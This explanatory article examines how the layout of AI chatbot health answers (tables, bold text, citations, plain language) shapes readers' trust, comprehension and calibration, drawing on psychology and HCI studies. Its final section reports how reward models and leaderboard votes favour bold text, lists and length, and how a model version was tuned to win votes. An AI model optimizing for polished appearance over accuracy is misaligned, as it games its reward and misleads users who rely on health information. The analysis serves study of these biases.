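# How the presentation of AI-generated health information affects trust, comprehension and reliance

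## What do trust calibration and cognitive load mean?

Many people who would once have looked up a symptom on a search engine now ask a chatbot, and get a single written answer instead of a page of links. The chatbot uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to questions. Its health answers often have headings, bold type, tables, citations and a confident tone. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study how these features affect readers' understanding, mental effort and trust, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

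In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

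Suppose one of these people wants to know whether an adult can take acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen on the same day. In plain prose the answer might run like this:

> Most adults can take both on the same day if they keep to the dose on each packet. Too much acetaminophen can damage the liver, so people with liver disease should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding and harm the kidneys, so people with ulcers or kidney disease should ask first.

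A chatbot might equally present it like this:

> **Short answer: yes, for most adults.** Keep to the dose on each packet.

| | Acetaminophen | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| **Main danger** | Liver damage from too much | Stomach bleeding, kidney harm |
| **Ask a doctor or pharmacist first if you have** | Liver disease | Ulcers or kidney disease |
| **Source** | National health service page | Drug regulator's leaflet |

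The medical content is the same. If the cells in the rows on dangers and on who should ask first were swapped, the table would list liver damage as a danger of ibuprofen and ulcers as a reason to ask before taking acetaminophen. The answer would then be dangerous, but it would look just as orderly and still include its sources.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary here comes from engineering. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, covers autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, so a reader who believes the painkiller answer trusts it but doesn't rely on it until they take the tablets.

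Lee and See described trust as an attitude within a chain they took from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a patient may believe an answer that recommends a specialist but never book the appointment because it is too expensive. Conversely, someone with no doctor within reach may follow an answer they only half believe. A rating of trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of warnings about chatbots, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied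 on an AI system while their trust stayed much the same.

Reliance is also the harder of the two to measure in health. In a typical laboratory task a participant accepts or rejects a recommendation, and the experimenter checks the choice against a known answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that people looking for health information often lack the medical knowledge to check anything, and that their real decision may come earlier, when they choose whether to bring this sort of question to a chatbot at all. (They measured people's confidence in making that decision, alongside trust.)

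Many experimenters measure trust only with a questionnaire. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) chose to do this in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* and left behaviour to later work. Their participants rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI-generated information is trustworthy, that the output is accurate, and that the AI is well prepared to handle public health data. The third statement fits poorly with the others because it concerns the system in general. A reader could sensibly agree with it while thinking that the particular answer on the screen is wrong.

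### Calibration and sensitivity to accuracy

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the machine's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrated distrust with operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

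With health answers, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. Underreliance can also be serious, as when a reader rejects correct advice to go to an emergency room.

A person's trust can match a machine's overall ability without rising and falling as the machine does better and worse, so calibration is incomplete if it refers only to averages. Lee and See addressed this with two more terms. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates good performance from bad. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or just to the machine as a whole. If specificity is low, a person trusts ChatGPT as much on a question about blood thinners as on one about vitamin C.

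Sensitivity to accuracy, which is closely related to resolution, is the most useful measure for a reader who sees one answer at a time. It is the reader's trust in correct answers minus their trust in incorrect ones. In experiments that record decisions instead of ratings, it is the share of correct answers that readers accept minus the share of incorrect answers that they accept. A sensitivity of zero means that readers trust incorrect answers as much as correct ones, or accept them as often.

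High trust is different from low sensitivity, though people easily confuse the two. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See called this result unexpected, and it comes from only one condition, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Still, it is a good reason not to interpret a high trust score as gullibility.

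### One hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a reader sees 100 answers, of which 80 are right. With plain text, the reader accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. A persuasive format raises these figures to 85% and 55%. With a format that marks errors, the reader accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Plain text | Persuasive format | Format that marks errors |
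|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| **Correct decisions** | **68** | **77** | **80** |
| Right answers rejected | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| **Total cost, if accepting a wrong answer costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1** | **104** | **122** | **56** |

The persuasive format leads to 77 correct decisions, compared with 68 for plain text. Most of the answers are right, so readers who accept more answers, whether right or wrong, make more correct decisions. But they also accept 11 wrong answers instead of 8, and in medicine the two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. Rejecting a right answer may mean an unnecessary phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting a wrong one may mean an overdose. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one,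 the persuasive format does more harm overall: 11 × 10 + 12 = 122, compared with 8 × 10 + 24 = 104 for plain text.

The ranking of those two formats depends on the assumption that an accepted error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection. The persuasive format adds three accepted errors and removes twelve needless rejections, so it does more harm overall only if an accepted error is more than four times as harmful as a needless rejection. That won't be true for some questions. For example, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and in that decision, rejecting a correct "go now" may do more harm than accepting wrong advice.

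The system's accuracy also matters. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, and the reader accepted the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before, the persuasive format would do more harm than plain text only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If it were ten times as harmful, the persuasive format would do less harm than plain text. This is a reasonable argument for using persuasive formatting with very accurate systems, and it gets stronger as the systems improve. But at that ten-to-one ratio, the format that marks errors is still clearly better, with a total harm of 29 compared with about 42 for the persuasive format, counting each rejected right answer as 1. Readers also rarely know how accurate a system is on their own question.

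### Why average trust is not enough

The example also shows how an average can mislead. The reader accepts 64 of the 100 answers with plain text and 79 with the persuasive format. Since 80 answers are right, 79 looks like almost perfect calibration. But the reader now accepts more than half of the wrong answers. The acceptance rate is still 30 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as it was with plain text.

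Opinion polls cannot show whether people's trust in chatbots is well calibrated. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not too or not at all helpful. These favorable ratings may be deserved, but the pollsters did not know which of the chatbots' answers were right.

Neither a fall nor a rise in average trust shows that trust is better calibrated. Imagine a warning that makes the reader of plain text 15 points less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If accepting a wrong answer counts ten times as much as rejecting a right one, the weighted error total drops from 104 to 86. But correct decisions also drop, from 68 to 59, and the reader is no better at spotting errors. Drawing on the literature on reliance, Zhou and colleagues make the related point that lowering trust can lead people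 to avoid a system altogether without improving their judgement of when to use it. Researchers in this field increasingly aim for appropriate reliance rather than higher or lower trust.

To find out whether a format improves calibration, then, an experimenter has to vary the accuracy of the answers as well as their format. That takes four groups of participants, who see a plain correct answer, a plain incorrect one, a formatted correct one or a formatted incorrect one. The usual analysis fits an equation of this form:

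trust = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × formatted + b₃ × (correct × formatted)

Here "correct" and "formatted" are each 1 or 0. The baseline b₀ is trust in a wrong answer in plain text, b₁ is sensitivity to accuracy with plain text, and b₂ is what formatting adds to trust in a wrong answer. The interaction b₃ matters most, because it is how much formatting changes sensitivity to accuracy. In the 100-answer example, b₁ is 30 points. For the persuasive format, b₂ is +15 and b₃ is 0. For the format that marks errors, b₂ is −20 and b₃ is +30. A study that shows participants only correct answers cannot estimate b₂ or b₃.

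Interactions are harder to detect than average effects of the same size. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of b₃ is twice that of the average effect of formatting, so researchers need about four times as many participants to estimate b₃ with the same precision. A small study that finds no significant interaction therefore leaves it mostly uncertain whether one exists.

Whether the persuasive format appears to change sensitivity can also depend on the scale. In percentage points, sensitivity stays the same. Logistic regression, a common method for accept-or-reject data, uses log-odds, and on that scale the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grows from about 1.25 to 1.53. An analyst could honestly report a small improvement, even though the reader accepted 11 wrong answers instead of 8. This is a good reason to publish the raw acceptance rates next to any coefficient.

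Ahmed and colleagues used a design of this kind to study bold text. They showed five sets of hospital discharge instructions, each beside a version generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI version either kept the clinical content or had critical details deliberately altered in three places, and it either had key passages in bold or did not. Readers could catch the errors by comparing the AI version with the original on the screen, but an ordinary chatbot user has no original to compare.

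Their hypotheses show how easily the level of trust is confused with its calibration. They reasoned that bold text should help readers compare the two versions, and so improve calibration "rather than simply increasing or decreasing trust". But they then hypothesized that bold text goes with higher trust, which doesn't follow. If the reasoning is right, bold text should raise trust in the correct versions and lower it in the altered ones, an interaction that might leave average trust unchanged. They did hypothesize an interaction for learned dependency, a reader's habit of relying on AI, which they expected to shrink the gap in trust between correct and incorrect versions.

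### Cognitive load

Formatting may also change how hard an answer is to read. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and combine information while they think. The educational psychologist John Sweller based a theory of instruction on this idea in the 1980s, and in 1998 Sweller, Jeroen van Merriënboer and Fred Paas described a version with three kinds of load.

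*Intrinsic* load comes from the material, mainly from how many connected things a reader must keep in mind at once. Whether ibuprofen is safe for a person with kidney disease who takes a blood thinner is a hard question in any format. *Extraneous* load comes from poor presentation. If a paragraph names a drug in its first sentence and the danger in its fifth, the reader has to search for the warning. *Germane* load is the effort of understanding, such as working out that the cold remedy already in the cupboard also contains acetaminophen. In theory, a good table reduces the searching and leaves readers more capacity for understanding.

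Researchers often measure cognitive load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 after research on workload in aviation and other tasks. Respondents rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full procedure, they also compare the scales in 15 pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload, and researchers weight the ratings by these choices. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the ratings. Both methods give a single score, usually from 0 to 100. None of the six scales corresponds to intrinsic, extraneous or germane load, so a NASA-TLX score cannot show which type of load has changed.

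Researchers dispute whether any questionnaire can separate the three kinds of load. In 2013, Jimmie Leppink and colleagues gave ten questions to students in statistics classes and found that the responses fell into three groups that fitted the theory. Ton de Jong had objected in 2010 that researchers tend to label load after seeing the results, calling extra load germane if students learned more and extraneous if they learned less. Labelling load this way makes the theory fit any result. Slava Kalyuga argued in 2011 that germane load is redundant, since effort spent on understanding is effort spent on the intrinsic difficulty of the material, and Sweller had by then moved towards a similar view. Readers who found a passage hard may also be unable to tell whether the subject or the writing was to blame.

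The sceptics' case seems strong enough to act on in research on health answers, but researchers can still measure how presentation affects load. An experimenter can keep the content of an answer fixed, change only the layout, and randomly assign readers to one version. Because the material is equally difficult in both versions, a difference in rated load between the groups comes from the presentation, and readers don't have to identify which kind of load they felt.

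A lower cognitive load rating does not show whether the presentation helped readers understand the answer. Readers may report low mental demand and little effort because the layout made the information easy to find and they understood it with capacity left over, or because they glanced at the bold line, felt that the matter was settled and stopped reading. Ahmed and colleagues draw on research into cognitive offloading, the practice of handing mental work to an outside system, which suggests that people who habitually leave evaluation to a machine put less and less of their own effort into it. Lee and See argue that trust is useful because it takes the place of supervision when people cannot watch or understand everything. A trusting reader therefore has less work to do and may well rate the task as easy.

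A high load score doesn't prove that readers scrutinized an answer either, since a reader lost in a dense paragraph may accept its conclusion out of fatigue. Researchers can interpret a load score only if they also test comprehension and include answers that contain errors. Suppose readers of the painkiller table report less effort than readers of the prose. If they also remember the dangers better and object when the cells are in the wrong places, the table has made understanding easier. If they miss the misplaced cells, they may have saved effort by not checking.

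## Why would the look of an answer change whether it is believed?

If readers accept the painkiller table with its cells in the wrong places, something other than the medical content has persuaded them. According to dual-process theories, readers rely on a cue, such as a citation, instead of thinking about the content. According to research on fluency, they are persuaded by the feeling that the text was easy to read. Two other theories, from research on websites and computers, concern what readers notice on a page and what they believe about machines. A simpler possibility is that a clear layout raises trust because it helps readers understand the answer. If so, it should raise trust in correct answers and lower it in wrong ones.

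### Cues in place of arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model both date from the 1980s. In both, people weigh a message's arguments carefully only if they are motivated and able to. Otherwise they fall back on rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right".

In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students heard arguments for requiring everyone at their university to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Among students who thought the exam would start the next year and so affect them, agreement depended mainly on how good the arguments were. Among those who thought it would start in ten years, agreement depended more on whether the arguments supposedly came from a high-school class or a national commission on higher education.

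A tidy table with sources should therefore impress an idly curious reader whether or not its cells are right, while a pharmacist with a stake in the question should read the cells and catch any errors. Most people who ask about their own health fall between these two, because they care a lot but can check little. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran studied a similar situation in 1994, using descriptions of a new telephone answering machine. Students who thought their opinion mattered judged the machine by its description when that description was clearly good or clearly bad. When the description was ambiguous, they still thought about it carefully, but their thoughts were more favourable if it supposedly came from *Consumer Reports* than if it came from a discount store. A plausible wrong answer is similarly ambiguous to a reader who can't check it, so even a careful reader may find reasons to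 agree with it because it looks official.

These models are hard to refute. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same citation can work as a cue for one reader and as an argument for another, so a researcher can fit almost any result to the model afterwards. Not every visible cue matters, either. In *Effects of fact-checking warning labels and social endorsement cues*, Koch, Frischlich and Lermer started from the heuristic-systematic model and showed participants a fake news post about climate change in a mock Facebook feed, either with or without likes, shares and views. Removing these had no effect, according to DemoResilDigital's *Fact-checking warning labels do have an effect on climate change fake news* (2023).

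### Ease mistaken for truth

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements to be true more often. The usual explanation is that text that is easy to read feels familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign of truth because they have usually met true statements more often than false ones.

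People learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, and they can unlearn it. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements that tended to be false when they were easy to read, and the participants came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Chatbot users get no such training, because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones and few users find out which answers were wrong.

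If readers trust an answer because it feels easy to read (its fluency), a clean table should raise trust even without its row of sources, and should raise it just as much when the entries are in the wrong cells. A reader's motivation should matter less than it does in the dual-process models, because attentive readers feel that ease too.

Making health answers harder to read would have an obvious drawback and would not reliably make people more careful. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick puzzles when the puzzles were in a hard-to-read font. But in 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect.

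### What readers notice and what they take it to mean

B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher on persuasive technology, proposed prominence-interpretation theory in 2003 to explain how people judge websites. An element of a page affects credibility only if a reader notices it (prominence) and judges it to be a good or bad sign (interpretation). Fogg treated the effect as the product of the two, so a citation that nobody notices does not affect credibility, however reputable the source.

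Fogg and colleagues asked 2,684 people to compare pairs of websites and comment on their credibility. The look of the site came up in 46.1% of the comments, more than any other feature. This is good evidence that people notice a site's design, but weaker evidence that design affects what they believe, since they may mention it simply because it is easy to talk about.

Labels on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, show why interpretation needs separate attention. In a series of studies reported in *Caution preprint* (2022), Wingen found that non-scientists trusted findings from preprints less than findings from peer-reviewed journals, but only if they had read a short explanation of the difference. Similarly, a reader may take bold text in a health answer to mean "important", "certain" or "checked". The theory does not predict which, so researchers have to ask readers.

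In Fogg's theory, whether a table or a bold line raises trust depends on whether readers notice it and what they think it means. Experimenters can record both alongside the trust rating, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting the effect of a particular feature.

### Beliefs about machines

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, argued in 2008 that features of an interface trigger rules of thumb that people use to judge credibility. One such rule is the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective and accurate but have no feelings. In a 2019 experiment, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim asked people to book a flight through an online agent. Participants who strongly held this belief about machines were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one.

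This belief could raise or lower trust in a health answer. A reader who thinks of machines as calculators may trust a chatbot more on the maximum dose of a painkiller, and less on how to tell a parent about a diagnosis. A rigid table might make an answer seem more mechanical and objective. But chatbot users already know they are using a machine, so the belief may affect their trust in all its answers, whatever their layout.

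The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for the painkiller table:

| Explanation | What would raise trust in the table | Whose trust would rise most | Effect if the cells are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues (dual-process models) | The row of sources, an official look | Readers who don't care or can't check | Trust still rises |
| Fluency | Easy reading, with or without sources | Most readers | Trust still rises |
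| Prominence-interpretation | Anything noticed and taken as a good sign | Readers who notice it and think well of it | Depends on whether readers notice the error |
| Machine heuristic | Signs that a machine produced it | People who think machines are objective | Trust still rises |
| Better understanding | Correct content that is easy to find | Readers who know enough to compare it with something | Trust falls |

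### The easiness effect

Experiments by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues in Germany come closest to testing plain-language health answers. In *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), laypeople read short texts arguing for causal claims about medical issues. One version was full of technical terms, and the easier version put them into everyday words. The issue was equally complex in both. After reading the easier version, people agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert. The researchers called this the easiness effect.

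Scharrer's team then tested real journalism in *When science becomes too easy*. Fradera (2017) describes the study in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. In it, 73 German adults imagined that a friend had a health problem and wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read four published articles, two from outlets for experts and two from the popular press, without knowing where they had appeared. The results were similar, with readers agreeing more with the claims in the popular articles and feeling more confident in their judgements. However, the popular articles had less detail as well as simpler vocabulary, so readers also had fewer caveats to consider.

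A later experiment by the same group, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), gives a sense of the size of the effect. In it, 43 students who believed that humans are causing climate change each read two easy and two difficult texts about its causes and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | After easy texts | After difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
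| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in judging the claim from present knowledge | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

(One sentence in the paper describes the last difference the wrong way round, but the averages and the discussion agree.)

These differences are noticeable but not overwhelming, and they came almost entirely from texts that fitted the students' beliefs. Easy wording made no detectable difference to agreement with texts that gave the sun's activity or the earth's orbit as the cause. Although those claims are scientifically weak, easy wording probably didn't make the students more sensitive to accuracy. They already held the better-supported view, and people who start with a false belief might become more confident in that belief instead. The evidence that the effect differed between the two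 kinds of text was also borderline for agreement (p = 0.066), though clearer for the author's credibility.

About a third of the students who explained their verdict on a difficult text mentioned how hard it was to follow, but only a few mentioned how easy an easy text was. This fits the idea that ease of reading affects judgement without readers noticing.

Researchers have suggested two mechanisms that could make easy texts more convincing. Readers may feel that an easy text is true, as in the fluency experiments, or they may conclude that the subject is simple enough for them to judge. If only the second mechanism were at work, telling readers that a topic is complex should remove the effect. When Scharrer and colleagues did this in 2014, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler's *Watch Out*, warnings that fact-checkers disputed the text made 41 laypeople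 more sceptical of fictitious health claims, but these readers apparently still found the easy versions more convincing. A dual-process theorist might have expected the warnings to make people read more carefully and rely less on ease.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) extended the effect to animated videos. In it, 179 people saw summaries of studies in plain or scientific language, and those who saw the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt more able to evaluate them. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, found with 650 participants that jargon made information harder to process and so increased resistance to persuasion. But Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested 1,192 people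 and did not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon. Readers of plainer text still rated the author as more honest and well-meaning, and ease of processing helped to explain the credibility ratings.

The study by Fick and colleagues deserves a lot of weight because of its size. In Scharrer's 2017 and 2021 experiments, each person read both easy and difficult texts, so the contrast was hard to miss. Chatbot users rarely see the same kind of answer in two styles. But the video study used separate groups and still found an effect, so the contrast can't fully explain the results. On balance, the finding that easy text seems more credible is fairly secure, but there is weaker support for the finding that it makes people feel they can do without an expert.

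### Trivial graphs and brain images

Easy wording changes the text, but some researchers have claimed that even a decoration with no new information can persuade people if it looks scientific. The best-known case is Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science* (2014), whose experiments Aner Tal described in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first experiment, 61 people recruited online read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Those who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 out of 9, compared with 6.12 for those who saw only the text. With the chart, 97% said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% without it.

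The second percentage gap is large, but the groups were small (28 of 29 people against 21 of 31). In a second experiment, with 56 students, a chart raised the rating from 4.66 to 5.75, and people who said they believed in science responded to it more strongly. Students with and without a chart remembered the reduction equally well, so Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart worked as a symbol of science and not as an aid to understanding.

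Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen doubted this. The chart may instead have helped people see how well the drug worked. The text gives some reason to think so, because it called the change "a drop of forty percent" when it was a drop of 40 percentage points, or 46% of the original rate. The chart's two bars show the size of the drop clearly. People can also repeat a number without grasping how large it is.

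In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) ran four replications with 623 people in total. The chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and in some cases less. It seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly. Tal has described another study of 111 people from the original laboratory that again found an effect, but the independent replications were much larger. Journals have retracted several of Brian Wansink's other papers for problems such as duplicated material and unreliable data. They had not retracted the paper on graphs when Discover Magazine published *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper*.

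Research on brain images followed a similar course. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short neuroscience articles, some with faulty reasoning, such as the argument that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. Students thought the reasoning was better when the article came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no image. Lawyers and ethicists worried that such pictures might sway juries. Robert Michael and colleagues then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. In 2013 they combined their data with the original results and concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

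Research has supported the persuasive effect of neuroscience language more consistently than that of brain images. Deena Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008 that irrelevant phrases such as "brain scans indicate" made poor explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues later confirmed that irrelevant neuroscience text raises ratings of explanations, and found that adding a brain image to the text had no further effect.

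### When difficult words help

The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience is hard to explain by fluency, since technical terms make a text harder to read. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested when jargon helps in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. One said that crushing candy makes light because crushing it can result in visible light. Adding jargon about "charged leptons" made this kind of explanation more satisfying by 0.68 points on the rating scale. Replacing ordinary words with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.40 points, even though readers found the explanation harder to understand. When the explanation was complete, adding jargon made no difference to satisfaction, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered it.

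Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. For example, readers told that scented candles cause bladder cancer through "changes in base excision repair mechanisms" suppose that these mechanisms explain how the candles cause cancer. Invented words also made circular explanations more satisfying, so readers weren't learning anything from the terms. Perceived expertise alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations but made only the circular ones more satisfying.

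This result is worrying for health answers because the benefit of jargon went to the empty explanations. If jargon affects trust in the same way, it would make trust depend less on an answer's quality, as well as raising it on average. However, the experiments measured satisfaction with an explanation, which is not the same as belief in it, and they compared empty explanations with full ones, not false with true. The illusion also shrank when people had to give their own explanation.

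Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues compared ease with scientific style in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* by varying both in summaries that 1,467 lay readers rated. Their subtitle summarizes the result as "Scientificness surpasses easiness". A chatbot can offer both by putting a plain summary at the top and technical terms and references underneath.

### Which explanations survive

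The idea that almost any scientific-looking decoration persuades has the weakest support. Large replications found that simple charts and brain scans had little or no effect, so a table or icon in a health answer may not raise trust just by being there. The evidence still supports a modest effect of fluency on credibility, but fluency can't explain why hard words sometimes make an answer more credible. Dual-process models can accommodate that finding, because readers who can't judge the content may use jargon as a cue. These models still need Cruz and Lombrozo's addition that readers use the cue mainly where they sense a gap in the explanation. The findings don't rule out prominence-interpretation theory, partly because it predicts so little. Research on charts and jargon doesn't test the machine heuristic, which requires experiments that change who or what readers think wrote the answer.

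Experimenters could separate the remaining explanations, fluency and cues, by comparing a cleanly laid out painkiller answer that has no sources with a dense paragraph that has references. Fluency is the better explanation if readers trust the clean version more, and cues are if they trust the dense one more. Swapping the cells in half of the versions would then test whether either feature does more than make readers likelier to agree.

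## Why do AI health answers look polished whether or not they are right?

A table in which a chatbot confuses the dangers of two painkillers usually looks as neat as a correct one. Companies train chatbots to write answers that people prefer, and people's preferences depend on how an answer looks as well as whether it is right. Appearance is also easier for a chatbot to improve than accuracy.

### How training rewards form

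An LLM first learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Companies then usually train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers from thousands of these choices. The LLM then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the LLM more likely to write answers that score well.

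Reward models usually learn their scores from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as it can, without taking their reasons into account. If raters who know little medicine choose the painkiller table because it looks clearer, the reward model learns to score tables highly, including tables with cells in the wrong places.

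In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly such models favour bold text, lists and other features of presentation. For each feature, they took 200 pairs of answers, one with the feature and one with it removed, and asked the models which was better. A model that ignored the feature would choose the version with it about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. Of six open-source preference models, four chose bold text more than 95% of the time.

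The bias isn't inevitable, since one of the six models chose bold only 37.5% of the time. It had learned from ratings in which GPT-4 scored each answer separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, instead of naming a favourite. But a small amount of training data can create a bias. When Zhang and colleagues took about 71,600 comparisons without bold text and added roughly 500 in which the bold version won, the resulting reward model chose bold 88% of the time, compared with 57.5% without the additions. A small LLM trained with their reward models wrote more bold text and lists than before, even with the reward model that had no added comparisons.

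Human raters have the same preferences, but weaker ones. In nearly 50,000 votes by chatbot users, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Users also favoured bold text and lists, though less than GPT-4 did. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes people's preference for longer answers as consistent but modest. Even a modest preference matters because training amplifies it, and an LLM can add headings to every answer, including the incorrect ones.

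Raters also miss errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. They rated some answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes a way to correct reward models that favour length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

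### Separating style from content

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each one a single strength score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's researchers adjusted the ranking for style by adding four terms:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headings + γ₄ × bold

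Each style term is A's count minus B's, divided by their total and then put on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matter a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but almost nothing when they have 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the four γ coefficients together. If a chatbot wins mainly when its answers are longer, the regression attributes many of those wins to length, and the chatbot's strength score falls.

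Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. If the style measures were scaled by their standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer has about 28% higher odds of winning. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. After adjusting for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

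Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. According to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped in the ranking once the regression adjusted for tone and style. Meta had customized that version "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), so developers can evidently aim for votes. Style may have different effects when a chatbot searches the web, though. Arena went back to the unadjusted ranking for search answers in August 2025 because the effects differed enough there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

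The most detailed follow-up, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works in much the same way. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning after adjusting for other formatting and for which model wrote it, and 11% higher odds after also adjusting for length and vocabulary. The association with bold seemed stronger for health questions (36%, compared with 22% for all topics in the same analysis), but the estimates for single topics are imprecise.

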